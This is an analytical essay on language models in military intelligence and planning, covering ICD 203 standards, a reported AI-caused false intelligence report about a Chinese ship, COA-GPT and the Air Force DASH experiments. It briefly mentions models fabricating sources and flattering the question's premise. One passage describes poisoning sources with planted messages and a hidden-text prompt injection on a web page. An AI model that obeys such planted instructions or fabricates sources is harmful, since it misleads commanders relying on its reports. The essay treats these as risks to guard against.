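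Evidence closer to intelligence work comes from cyber security. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) tests language models on three stages of a threat analyst's job: sorting incoming articles, searching more deeply, and drafting the report. The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) describes an evaluation with these stages. In that evaluation, models produced usable structured drafts early on, but none wrote acceptable final reports on hard questions such as who was behind an attack. No study in the survey showed a language model fully meeting the standard for verified intelligence, which requires traceable claims, calibrated confidence and visible disagreements between sources.

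### What the standards ask for

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates American intelligence agencies, issued a written version of that standard as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources, and to follow nine rules of analytic tradecraft. These rules apply to every analytic product. The directive doesn't mention AI and has no exemption for machine-written reports.

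A language model can easily meet the rules about presentation. It puts the main message first, writes clearly and works fast. It can also use the approved terms for probability, in which "likely" means 55 to 80% and "very likely" 80 to 95%. The rules about the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement are harder for it to meet.

| Rule | What a model easily writes | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
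| Describe the sources and their quality | A citation after each sentence | The source supports the sentence and was in a position to know |
| Express uncertainty | "Very likely" | Such judgments come true 80 to 95% of the time |
| Separate information from judgment | "We assess that..." | What follows is an inference, and the statements beside it come from sources |
| Analyse alternatives | Two other explanations | Someone weighed them, and the evidence could have changed the conclusion |
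| Explain changes from earlier analysis | "This is consistent with previous reporting" | The model had the previous reports |

A model is only partly politically independent. It has no career to risk by contradicting a minister, but its answers often favour the conclusion the question suggests. An officer who asks for evidence that a ship carries weapons, for example, may get a well-written argument that it does.

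An agency could measure some of this by collecting 100 judgments that a model marked "very likely" and counting how many came true. If only 60 did, the model would be overconfident, however careful its wording. The agency could also run the same sources through the model 20 times to see whether the conclusion changed from "likely" to "unlikely".

Air University, the US Air Force's education centre, has published a research question titled *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*. It comes from the intelligence staff of the 55th Wing, a reconnaissance unit, who ask how to verify that a language model meets the directive on objectivity, political independence and traceable sources. They call a model's ability to summarise "too powerful a tool to ignore", but object that identical inputs can produce different outputs and that a model may fabricate sources. They write that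 a human analyst who behaved like that would lose colleagues' trust. The publication gives no results.

Reports written by people are hard to score too. In *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, van Gelder (2019) asked whether ODNI's scale for rating reports against the directive was reliable or even valid. If two trained raters disagree about the same human-written report, their scores for a machine-written one will be a poor measure of its quality.

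### A Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the Hindustan Times' summary of CNN's reporting, an analyst at a special operations command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

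According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air by the time officials examined the report more closely and found the error. CNN's account rests on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, which could not establish what the ship was carrying.

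If the account is right, using AI to format the report did as much harm as using it to produce the answer. Formatting added no evidence, but it made a chatbot's answer look like a document officers are used to trusting. A label like the NGA's might have prompted questions sooner, but one used only for products no human has touched would not have applied, because an analyst queried the chatbot and sent the report.

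### Errors that look like evidence

The analyst's chatbot misread real material. A model can also cite a source that doesn't exist, especially when it writes from memory. Software can easily catch this error by checking each citation against the documents the system retrieved. It is much harder to check whether a real document supports the sentence that cites it, as SmartBook's citations show.

A report can sound too confident because a qualifier was lost, as with the patrol leader's report from the bridge. A model can also add a term like "highly likely" because intelligence reports usually use such terms. Under the directive, the term should express a judgment about the evidence, but a reader can't tell from the text whether anyone made that judgment.

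Repetition is a subtler problem. Suppose that an officer thinks it equally probable that a ship is or isn't carrying weapons parts, and that a certain kind of report is three times as probable if it is. One report raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. Three independent reports multiply them:

$$1\times3\times3\times3=27$$

Odds of 27 to 1 are a probability of about 96%. But if three newspapers all copied one news agency, there is only one report, and the probability is still 75%. SmartBook chooses its five passages for relevance and doesn't test whether they share an origin. Nearly 30% of its sentences had more than one citation, which looks like corroboration even when the cited passages come from the same source. Human analysts also mistake copies for independent reports, but they can recognise a phrase they read earlier that morning. A program needs an explicit step that traces each passage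 to its first publication.

An enemy can exploit all of this. The directive tells analysts to consider "possible denial and deception" when they describe a source, and deception is easier against a system that reads everything. In the river crossing, an enemy that wanted the brigade to believe the northern ford was mined could post 200 false messages, supposedly from villagers, about explosions there. The clustering step would identify a major event, the language model would generate sensible questions about it, and the draft would answer them with accurate citations and working links to the false messages.

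Planted text can also be written for the model instead of the reader. A web page might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to describe the ford as impassable. A language model receives its instructions and its source material as one stream of tokens, so it may follow the planted instruction. Developers can train models to resist this and can strip hidden text, but neither defence always works. SmartBook acknowledges that it did not rigorously assess whether its news sources were credible. A secret network would keep out most planted pages, but not false stories from agents or intercepted calls.

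### Fluent drafts and late ones

Martin's *AI and expertise*, published under a pen name in the CIA's journal, describes intelligence as delegation, in which decision-makers hand some of their observing and interpreting to people with access they lack. An analyst who uses a language model then delegates part of that work to the model.

Critics of this second delegation worry most that analysts may give a fluent, well-organised assessment more weight than its evidence deserves, especially late in a shift. A model can also influence analysts before there is a draft to check. If it proposes the questions and the first three hypotheses, the analyst may judge those three carefully and never think of a fourth. Junior analysts could suffer most, since they learn judgment partly by writing bad drafts and having senior analysts criticise them. One remedy is for analysts to write down their own view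 before they read the model's assessment, much as a commander analyses a mission separately from the staff. Agencies could also mark which passages a model wrote and keep the prompts, so that reviewers can see how the prompts shaped the text.

Defenders of the tools reply that human reports have flaws too. Gangi Reddy and colleagues point out that these reports take a long time, can contain bias and factual errors, and leave out material because nobody can read it all. The NGA likewise warns that it could miss critical intelligence because people cannot process everything it collects. Timeliness is one of the directive's five standards, so a careful assessment that arrives after the decision also fails the directive. In a speech that DiMolfetta (2026) covered in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, argued that a risk-free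 approach to new technology "doesn't exist" and that the agency has to move fast.

The reply is strong for sorting, translating and first summaries, because often nobody would otherwise read the material. It is weaker for key judgments. Human analysts are biased in different directions, so arguing over a draft exposes some of their errors. If an agency builds one model into every platform, it can make the same error for every analyst. Two analysts in different buildings would then reach the same wrong conclusion, and their superiors would probably take the agreement as confirmation.

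## COA-GPT, the US Army's generator of plans

COA-GPT is an experimental program that uses a language model to draft courses of action. The Army Research Laboratory, which does the US Army's fundamental research, built it. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) described an early version in *COA-GPT* and tested it in a modified video game. They printed the instructions the model receives, which is unusual for military AI, so outsiders can follow how a mission and a map become a proposed manoeuvre.

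COA-GPT's plans give every unit a command that software can carry out directly, though the published test used only units in a game. The plans are therefore a step closer to action than an intelligence report, where a false sentence does harm only if somebody believes it and acts on it.

### What the model receives

In the test, the model received a mission, a description of the terrain and a list of forces. The mission was to move from the west side of a river to the east over several bridges, destroy all hostile forces and finally seize an objective called OBJ Lion East. The terrain description was one paragraph with the names and coordinates of four bridges. The list gave the number, type, side and position of every unit. It was in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that both a language model and ordinary software can process. A second version of COA-GPT also received a satellite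 image with the units drawn on it.

The program adds standing instructions to this, which state that the model assists a military commander, must give every friendly unit one command, and may not command hostile units. The model can choose between two commands. One sends a unit to a point on the map and has it fight whatever it meets on the way. The other sends a unit to attack a specific enemy unit.

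The instructions also include five sentences of excerpts from military doctrine. These list six forms of manoeuvre, such as envelopment and frontal attack, along with four offensive and three defensive tasks, but define none of them. The model therefore relies on its general training to interpret terms such as "envelopment". Goecks and Waytowich used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for text and GPT-4 with vision for text and pictures, and did not train either model further.

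The test prompt included no information about fuel, ammunition, time or how many losses the commander would accept. It also had no separate statement of the commander's intent.

### A plan in the paper's format

The plan below is invented, but it follows the paper's template and uses positions from the paper's map. It shortens the unit numbers and shows three of the sixteen friendly units.

```
"coa_id_0": {
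  "name": "Operation Southern Push",
  "overview": "Armor attacks towards OBJ Lion East while
     mechanized infantry holds Bridge Bear and aviation
     strikes the defenders near the river. Feasible because
     all units are within reach of a bridge. Acceptable
     because air support should keep losses low...",
  "task_allocation": [
    {"unit_id": 101, "unit_type": "Armor",
     "alliance": "Friendly", "position": {"x": 12, "y": 203},
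     "command": "attack_move_unit(101, 200, 89)"},
    {"unit_id": 102, "unit_type": "Mechanized infantry",
     "alliance": "Friendly", "position": {"x": 14, "y": 219},
     "command": "attack_move_unit(102, 81, 179)"},
    {"unit_id": 103, "unit_type": "Aviation",
     "alliance": "Friendly", "position": {"x": 10, "y": 114},
     "command": "engage_target_unit(103, 901, 99, 143)"}
  ]
}
```

On this map, x increases to the east and y to the south. The armour starts in the south-west and fights its way to the objective at (200, 89). The mechanised infantry goes to the far end of Bridge Bear and stays there. The aviation unit attacks hostile unit 901, a mechanised infantry unit just beyond the river. The program draws the plan on a map, so the commander doesn't have to read the code. Blue arrows show movement and red ones show attacks, with the plan's name and a short description beside it.

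In the overview, the model has to explain why its plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, which are four of the Army's five screening tests. The fifth is completeness, which the instructions define as every unit having a command. The Army's definition is much broader and also covers supply. The published method has no step for checking the model's explanations, and a model can easily write that losses should be low even if they won't be. The test prompt was for a single plan at a time, so the model had no other plan to distinguish it from.

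The format also limits what a plan can contain. Each unit follows its first command until the battle ends or a new plan arrives, and each command has one destination. If the armour is sent to the objective, the game's software determines which bridge it crosses, but if it is sent to a bridge, it stops there. In the summary of the paper's sample plan, "Operation Multiple Bridges", the force secures crossings at several places before making a concentrated attack on the objective. Neither type of command can tell a unit to wait for the others, so the units might not follow that sequence even if a commander approved it.

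Errors in the code can be hard to see. In the template Goecks and Waytowich printed, the line for an aviation unit contains a command for the mechanised infantry unit above it. The line is only a placeholder to show the model the format, but a tired officer looking at arrows on a map might miss a similar mismatch, which ordinary software could catch by comparing two numbers.

### Two comments from the commander

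The commander can reply to a plan in ordinary words, and the model then writes a revised one. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used the same two prewritten comments for every plan. In the first, they told the model to make both aviation units engage the enemy's aviation unit directly. In the sample plan, this would give unit 103 a new target, and the other two lines could stay unchanged.

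The second comment was that only the scout unit should go to Bridge Bobcat, the northernmost bridge, and that all other units except the aviation should split into two groups and move towards the two enemy artillery units, using the first of the two commands. The paper's example of a revised plan follows both comments.

This is good evidence that the model could turn a spoken-style instruction into sixteen correct commands. It is weaker evidence that COA-GPT plans well with human help, because the second comment specifies most of the plan, including the number of groups, their targets and the command to use.

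If the model follows the comments literally, its plan also omits the objective. The aviation goes after the enemy's aircraft, the scout goes to a bridge, and all other units go after the artillery. Unless the artillery is at OBJ Lion East, no unit would be going there to seize it. Such a plan would fail the Army's suitability test.

### Five plans, fifty battles

Goecks and Waytowich ran the plans in Operation TigerClaw, a scenario in which an American task force attacks across the Thar Thar Wadi. Army researchers had earlier built the scenario as a map in the commercial strategy game StarCraft II, and changed the speed, range, damage and health of the game's units to resemble those of real military units. The friendly side has nine armour units, three mechanised infantry, two aviation, one mortar and one reconnaissance. The enemy has 17 units, 12 of them mechanised infantry.

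The game's built-in AI, which is not a language model, controls the enemy. Its ground units take up fixed positions at the three main crossings and fire at anything that comes within range. Its aviation unit flies a fixed patrol over the same crossings.

The researchers compared COA-GPT with four agents from earlier work at the laboratory. All four used reinforcement learning, in which a program plays a game many times and adjusts itself to score higher. Two learned without guidance, one from images of the game and the other from lists of unit positions. The other two used the same two kinds of input but followed a curriculum that software had derived from one human demonstration. The researchers took the scores for all four from the earlier publication and didn't run the agents again.

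For each version of COA-GPT, the researchers generated five plans and simulated each one ten times. They recorded a total score, friendly losses and enemy losses.

- Without any comments, the text version scored higher on average than all four trained agents.
- The version with a picture scored only about as well as the earlier agents until it received comments. Extra information did not help by itself.
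- After the comments, both versions scored above the agents. The text version's score also rose and varied less from battle to battle.
- COA-GPT lost more of its own units than the trained agents did, even after both comments. Enemy losses were about the same.

Goecks and Waytowich suspect that COA-GPT's losses were higher because it gave each unit only one command, at the start of the battle, while the trained agents could give new commands throughout. A tank under COA-GPT's command that drove into an ambush therefore kept driving. The researchers accept this limitation in exchange for a plan that people can read and discuss.

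Fifty battles per version sounds like a fair number, but they came from only five plans. How much this matters depends on how far the plans differ. Suppose that the average scores of different plans vary with a standard deviation of 40 points, and that repeated battles with the same plan vary by another 40 (both figures are invented). The standard error of the overall average is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{40^2}{5}+\frac{40^2}{50}}\approx 18.8$$

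With fifty different plans and one battle each, it would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{40^2+40^2}{50}}=8$$

The uncertainty would be more than twice as large as an estimate based on the number of battles. Where two methods had similar scores, another five plans could easily reverse their order.

The speed comparison is also less clear than it looks. Training the best earlier agent took 112,000 simulated battles, whereas COA-GPT produced a plan in seconds. This is an advantage if the map or the forces change, because the agent would need new training. But a trained agent also acts at once, and the comparison leaves out the enormous effort OpenAI put into training GPT-4. The researchers left other terrain and forces for future work, so they had not yet tested how well the plans would adapt. They also didn't time a human staff on the same problem.

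### What the score counts

The total score adds 10 points for each unit that advances over a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed. It subtracts 10 for each unit that retreats over a bridge it had crossed, and 10 for each friendly unit lost. With $C$ for crossings, $E$ for enemy losses, $B$ for retreats and $F$ for friendly losses, the formula is

$$R=10\,(C+E-B-F)$$

COA-GPT's text version scored higher than the trained agents, despite about the same enemy losses and more friendly losses. Its advantage must therefore have come from the bridges, with either more units crossing or fewer turning back. That is useful in a river-crossing mission, but the abstract's claim of "superiority in generating strategically sound COAs" is much broader.

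Two invented results show what the formula favours. In the first, all 16 friendly units cross, destroy all 17 enemy units and lose eight of their own, for a score of 250. In the second, all 16 cross, destroy ten and lose two, for a score of 240. The first plan ranks higher although it loses half the force. Many commanders would choose it if the mission depended on destroying the enemy, and many others would not, but the formula ranks the plans before commanders see them. It also favours committing a unit over holding it back, even when the unit is lost. A tank that crosses, destroys one enemy and is then lost adds 10 points, while a tank kept in reserve adds none.

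The formula has no term for seizing the objective, so a plan that followed the researchers' two comments exactly could destroy the artillery, leave OBJ Lion East empty and still score well.

COA-GPT simulates a plan after the commander has approved it, whereas in the Army's process the staff war-games the plans before the commander chooses one. A commander who saw COA-GPT's results could still ask for changes, but would already have settled on a favourite.

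### Chance, will and a stationary enemy

The most detailed criticism of these measures is in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* by Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, who compared them with the body counts of the Vietnam War. Robert McNamara, then US defence secretary, wanted to measure progress in a war without a clear front line, and the number of enemy dead became the main measure. Units exaggerated the number to please their superiors, and it was a poor indicator of the enemy's willingness to keep fighting. Gallitelli cites a later survey in which only 2% of American commanders considered it an effective measure.

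Gallitelli fears that a count of destroyed enemy units could mislead planners in the same way. A plan that destroys the most units may look best even if an envelopment would have made most of the fighting unnecessary. COA-GPT's three measures also leave out harm to civilians, the population's attitude and the later consequences of a battle. He points out that the loss of a unit with an important leader counts the same as the loss of an ordinary one.

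His deeper objection comes from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who stressed that information is unreliable, that chance and morale affect every battle, and that the enemy reacts. TigerClaw models none of this. The program has the position of every hostile unit. Units obey at once and never get lost, and the defenders stay at their crossings whatever the attacker does. Repeating a battle ten times adds some variation but no new kinds of surprise. COA-GPT's list could include the soldiers the patrol leader saw under the bridge, but it has no field for their explosive charges or for the patrol leader's doubt. The game also gives the enemy no way to blow up the bridge.

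Gallitelli concludes that such a system risks "tactical overfitting", producing plans that are excellent in the simulated world but fail in the real one. He expects commanders to trust these plans too much because the figures look objective.

Parts of this criticism fit COA-GPT poorly. Overfitting normally means that a program has adapted too closely to its training data. That could well have happened to the agents that played thousands of battles on one map, but GPT-4 never trained on TigerClaw, and the researchers did not feed the scores back to it. The danger is that people might pick plans by their scores or adjust the tool until its scores go up. The body-count comparison is also imperfect because the game counts losses exactly, and no unit can exaggerate them to please a superior. One of the measures was also useful, since it revealed that COA-GPT loses more of its own units.

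The point about the enemy is much harder to answer. Goecks and Waytowich call the opposing force simplistic and want to replace it with one that has intentions and a strategy. A smaller step would be to keep the existing game but give COA-GPT a list in which a fifth of the enemy positions are wrong or missing, and let the defenders shift towards whichever bridge the attacker approaches. Researchers could then check whether the plans that did best before still do. If the ranking changed, the original scores would be little help to a commander choosing a plan.

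Gallitelli wants armies to keep using both metrics and AI. He considers force-ratio calculations indispensable for deciding how many units a task needs, as long as nobody treats them as predictions. He also sees advantages in COA-GPT, which could produce dozens of plans with different routes and risks, while a staff usually has time to evaluate two or three. He adds that doctrine in the prompt keeps the plans consistent even when the planners are tired or inexperienced. This seems overstated, given that the doctrine consists of five sentences.

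### Fort Irwin, July 2026

The Army Research Laboratory took a later version of COA-GPT to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July 2026. The main public account is the laboratory's press release *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), issued midway through the experiment.

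The most visible change is that leaders at several levels of command can show the program what they want by drawing on a shared map instead of describing everything in words. The laboratory hopes this will reduce misunderstandings between people and the software, and among people in different places. The drawing interface comes from a company called Hyssos Tech. The company offers a tool called Sketch-Thru-Plan, which it says lets users develop courses of action by speaking and sketching, without a keyboard or mouse. The Army does not say whether this is the interface at Fort Irwin.

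Drawing addresses a weakness of the first version. An officer who wants the armour to use the southern bridge can draw an arrow over it in a second, while the same instruction in words needs a name or a pair of coordinates. But an arrow may mean either that a unit should follow this exact route or that it should attack in this general direction, and the software has to interpret it one way.

The laboratory's main claim is that COA-GPT could compress planning "from days or hours to seconds". This compares the time a human staff needs for the whole process with the time the program needs to draft one plan. In the 2024 paper, producing a final plan took a few minutes once the commander's comments were included. If a brigade has eight hours to plan and normally spends two of them developing courses of action, cutting that step to five minutes would still leave a process of six hours and five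 minutes, a reduction of about 24%. The staff would also have to check a plan that none of them had written. A larger reduction would require machines that also handle mission analysis, war-gaming and the writing of orders.

The press release contains no measurements, and the Army does not seem to have published results from the exercise since. The Army has not made public how many soldiers used the program, how often they rejected its plans, which language model it ran on, or whether its plans were better than a staff's. For air planning, the Air Force has claimed that the best of several AI tools was faster than human planners and made fewer errors, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*.

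Results from 2024 can't fill the gap, because the laboratory built the current version so that researchers can swap its components easily, and the models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4 Turbo. The plans could be much better than those in the paper. But because the components can change, a good result at Fort Irwin would apply only to the combination tested, and the next exercise might use another.

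Amar Marathe, who manages the programme, responds to worries about automation: "We are not replacing Soldiers with AI—we are arming them with it." He says the tool makes military planners faster and more effective. The design supports his claim to the extent that a person enters the mission, comments on the drafts and approves the result. Gallitelli's criticism, however, concerns the information given to commanders, who can keep full authority and still choose badly if the three numbers on the screen leave out what matters.

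The laboratory seems aware that planners' work will change even if they keep their jobs. It intends to study how generative AI changes the duties of planning staffs and which mental skills planners will need most. Smaller headquarters may have to wait longer for such tools. *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* (2025) describes a gap between the general staffs of the US defence department, which already use AI, and lower tactical levels, where automated systems are still hard to introduce at scale.

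### Steps that still lack a working method

COA-GPT drafts plans, which is one step of the planning process, and the game supplied most of what the other steps would have had to provide. In a South Korean proposal, Park and colleagues examined what AI could do at every step. They report no test of their design, but their account is useful because it separates tasks that software already performs from tasks for which they can only propose a method.

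| Planning step | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the higher order | Language models that extract tasks from text | Dependable judgement about tasks the order leaves unstated |
| Analysing terrain and weather | Digital maps that combine roads, rivers, slopes and weather | Comparatively little |
| Locating unseen enemy units | Templates of how the enemy normally deploys | A tested model that adapts them to the ground and to new sightings |
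| Drafting plans | Generators such as COA-GPT | Evidence that the drafts include the options that matter |
| War-gaming the plans | Simulations with fixed rules | A simulation that copes with the variables of a modern battle |
| Recommending one | Scores for success and losses | An explanation that the commander can check |

Park and colleagues are most optimistic about drafting. If the routes, the enemy's positions and the available forces are known, they consider current AI good enough to generate all possible courses of action. Taken literally, that can't be right. In TigerClaw, sixteen units and four bridges already allow

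$$4^{16}\approx 4.3\text{ billion}$$

ways to decide who crosses where, before anyone considers timing. A useful generator has to find the few that differ in ways a commander would care about, and none of the published tests of COA-GPT measured whether it does.

War-gaming is a bigger obstacle. Park and colleagues want to replace simulations based on fixed rules with AI models trained on good plans from tactical discussions, doctrine and past battles. But past battles are few, and nobody knows how the rejected plans would have turned out. Doctrine and discussions record what officers believe works, so a model trained on them would partly repeat those beliefs as probabilities. The researchers also warn that a simulation must reflect how armies are organised. A game may let a hundred soldiers from different companies attack as one crowd, but a real company stays together and keeps to its own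 area.

For the recommendation, they insist that the software show how it arrived at each predicted outcome, in which phase a plan gains or loses its advantage, and what might need adjusting. They call explainable AI essential here but do not specify a method for it. An explanation written by a language model would not be enough, because it might not match what the simulation computed.

Finding the enemy units that nobody has seen may be the least settled step. Park and colleagues would start from the enemy's doctrine. In their example, command posts usually stand on high ground along the main line of attack, and artillery hides behind hills. The software would fit this pattern to the actual terrain, add confirmed sightings and then use a generative model to estimate where the remaining units are. This would work best against an enemy that follows its own manuals. An enemy that knew about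 the method could put decoys where its doctrine would place the guns and hide the real guns elsewhere.

Their map would show observed units with solid lines and estimated ones with dashed lines. COA-GPT's published format has no way to mark this difference. If software copied both kinds of unit into COA-GPT's list of units, an artillery battery that a model had guessed at would have a number, a type and exact coordinates like every other unit, and the plan could send half the force to attack it.

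## The US Air Force's tests of machines against human planners

The Army has published no test of COA-GPT against a human staff. The US Air Force tested other software against human planners in three experiments in Las Vegas in 2025, which it calls Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the third, it rated 97% of the best tool's plans as viable, compared with 48% of the human planners' plans.

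Most of the human participants were air battle managers, who follow the fighting on screens and direct aircraft to targets, tankers and safe routes. They often have only minutes to make a decision that an Army planning staff would study for hours.

### Three links in a chain

The Air Force team behind DASH divides command and control into 52 choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, and each sprint tested software for one of them. The three choices tested follow from one another, as Henley's definitions in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* show. Suppose a battle manager learns of an enemy radar. Software from DASH-1 would recommend a response, such as bombing, jamming or avoiding it. Software from DASH-2 would rank the aircraft and weapons that could bomb it. Software from DASH-3 would add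 the tankers, jammers and timing that the strike needs.

Each sprint lasted two weeks. Programmers watched battle managers work without AI, wrote or adapted tools, and improved them based on the battle managers' comments. The Air Force kept the events unclassified so that companies and allies could take part. It also ran the simulations and evaluated the results itself.

In DASH-1, battle managers first went through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then through a similar but not identical one with the new software, according to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). Comparing people with themselves is sensible, but because everyone worked without the software first, some of the improvement could come from practice. Letting half the crews start with the software would have separated the effect of practice from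 that of the software.

In DASH-2, battle managers worked through 45-minute simulations. When a tasking arrived, the software showed a ranked list of weapon systems, often with reasons. The managers had a wider choice than most were used to, including Army missile defences, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

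The DASH-3 problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship, according to Breaking Defense. People and tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports the official results.

Henley works in public affairs for the Air Force wing that helped host the sprints, and the figures below come from these articles.

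| | DASH-1 (April) | DASH-2 (July) | DASH-3 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software teams | Four from industry, one military | Six from industry, one military | Six from industry, one military |
| Human planners | American and Canadian | American | American, Canadian and British |
| Speed | Decision time fell seven-fold | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes |
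| Quantity | Three times as many valid solutions | 30 times as many options | No figure |
| Quality | Errors on par with human error | Accuracy on par with humans | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for humans |

How much faster the machines were depends heavily on what the Air Force counted. Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team behind DASH, said of DASH-2 that people took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action and the software took about eight seconds to produce ten. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts this at 400 times as many plans per minute. The time to a first set of options fell by a factor of 120. But Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop that the machines were sixteen times as fast. My guess is that his figure includes the time a person needed to choose. If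 so, 16 minutes became one, the person used much more of that minute than the software did, and the factor of sixteen is more useful to a commander.

### The best machine and the typical human

These figures compare one tool's 97% with the 48% that people typically achieved. The Air Force has not published the average for all the tools or the score of the best human crew. A unit that bought one of the other tools might get much worse plans. In DASH-2, about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid.

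Picking the best score also favours luck. Suppose that seven tools are equally good, that 85% of their plans are viable in the long run, and that evaluators score 30 independent plans from each (all invented figures). By chance, a tool's score would typically differ from 85% by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times0.15}{30}}\approx 6.5\text{ percentage points}$$

The highest of the seven scores would then average about 93%, even though no tool was better than the others. The Air Force would have to test the winner again on new problems to find out how good it really is.

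Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense says how many plans the percentages are based on, which affects how precise they are. A score of 97% could mean 29 viable plans out of 30 or 291 out of 300. The 95% confidence interval would be about 83 to 99% in the smaller test and 94 to 98% in the larger one. If people produced 12 viable plans out of 25, theirs would be about 30 to 66%. Even with such small numbers, luck would be a poor explanation for the whole gap, so the best tool probably did beat the people tested.

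DASH-3 put the people at a disadvantage, so it is harder to say whether the machine would beat them elsewhere. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that his team had taken them outside their normal training and given them an hour for problems that involved several services at once. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. Many forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that the group also included people with senior experience.

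These conditions are partly realistic. War is stressful, and a real crisis may well involve a ship or a jammer that an air battle manager knows little about, which is when a tool that retains every line of a spreadsheet is most useful. But the result is weaker evidence about battle managers' everyday work, where they might score far above 48%.

The "under a minute" figure for the best tool leaves out the time its developers spent preparing the inputs. They had normalised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. Nobody seems to have published how long that took. In an operation, reports arrive in different formats all day, and somebody would have to keep doing this work or automate it. Some companies may also have been familiar with the problem for a year. Henley describes a forerunner in September 2024 in which eight industry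 teams worked on generating courses of action for air battles.

More fundamentally, the comparison pits software against people, although the Air Force intends people to use the software. The most relevant figure would be the share of viable plans among those that people chose or corrected with a tool's help. A figure of 99% would mean that the people added something, while 90% would mean that they sometimes picked the wrong plan from a good list. The DASH-1 speed figure covers people and software together, but the Air Force has not published a comparable figure for the quality of the plans in DASH-3.

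### What "viable" could mean

Henley doesn't define "viable and tactically valid" or say who judged the plans. According to Ohlund, the tools considered risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces. This suggests that a viable plan was roughly one the forces could carry out and that would work against its target. The term would then cover the Army's test of feasibility and part of its test of suitability.

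It may not cover whether the losses would be acceptable or whether the options differed in any important way. A list of 300 options can be long without being varied. Five aircraft, six weapons and ten launch points already give

$$5\times6\times10=300$$

combinations, and a commander might see them as two or three ideas.

A battle manager might still spend several minutes improving a plan that an evaluator had judged viable. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and good starting points. She was describing how finished those plans were, not the share of plans that passed a test.

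The judging could be biased even if every judge was careful. If judges knew which plans came from software, their expectations might affect borderline cases. Software also tends to fill in every field of a plan neatly, while a person in a hurry may leave out a tanker that any colleague would know to add. To reduce both problems, the organisers could put all plans into the same format, hide their origin and have two judges score each plan separately. They would also need a written rule on whether a plan with a missing detail is invalid or just unfinished.

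### Whether language models did the planning

At least one company, the American software firm Raft, said it used language models in a DASH sprint. Raft described a platform that combined AI agents with "limited and large language models", according to Defense and Munitions' *Raft's agentic AI battle management capability showcased by US Air Force*. The sprint was probably DASH-1, because Raft mentions "BattleEffects", the Air Force's name for the outputs of that experiment. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* also describes agents that start tasks without waiting for a prompt. Such agents often run on a language model, but they don't have to.

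The evidence that teams used language models is weaker for DASH-3. Ohlund spoke of the risks of language models that lack training in military jargon, so some teams probably used language models. The Air Force has not named the companies or described how their tools work.

Matching weapons to targets is a standard problem for optimisation software, which could easily generate thousands of combinations. A language model might have turned the commander's guidance into numbers and written the reasons for each ranking, while that software did the planning. The 97% figure is therefore poor evidence that a program like COA-GPT, which has a language model write the plan itself, would do equally well.

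### Two accounts of the errors in DASH-2

In September 2025 the Air Force announced that the DASH-2 software's accuracy was on par with that of humans. Days later, Claude told reporters that the machine-generated plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was that the software could match a target with an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloudy weather. Cloud can block infrared light, so the weapon might not find its target.

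Both accounts can be true, because software that makes as many errors per plan as people do still produces plans that won't work. The Air Force hasn't published the human error rate in DASH-2, and the 48% from DASH-3 shows that "on par with humans" can be a low standard when the problems are unfamiliar. According to the official account, a single fix to one company's algorithm would have raised the share of its recommendations that were valid from 70% to more than 90%. The higher figure is an estimate, and Henley does not report a test of the corrected version.

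The official wording also obscures the effect of quantity. If people and software both get 30% of their options wrong, ten human options include three bad ones and 300 machine options include 90. A commander using the software then has thirty times as many bad plans to avoid.

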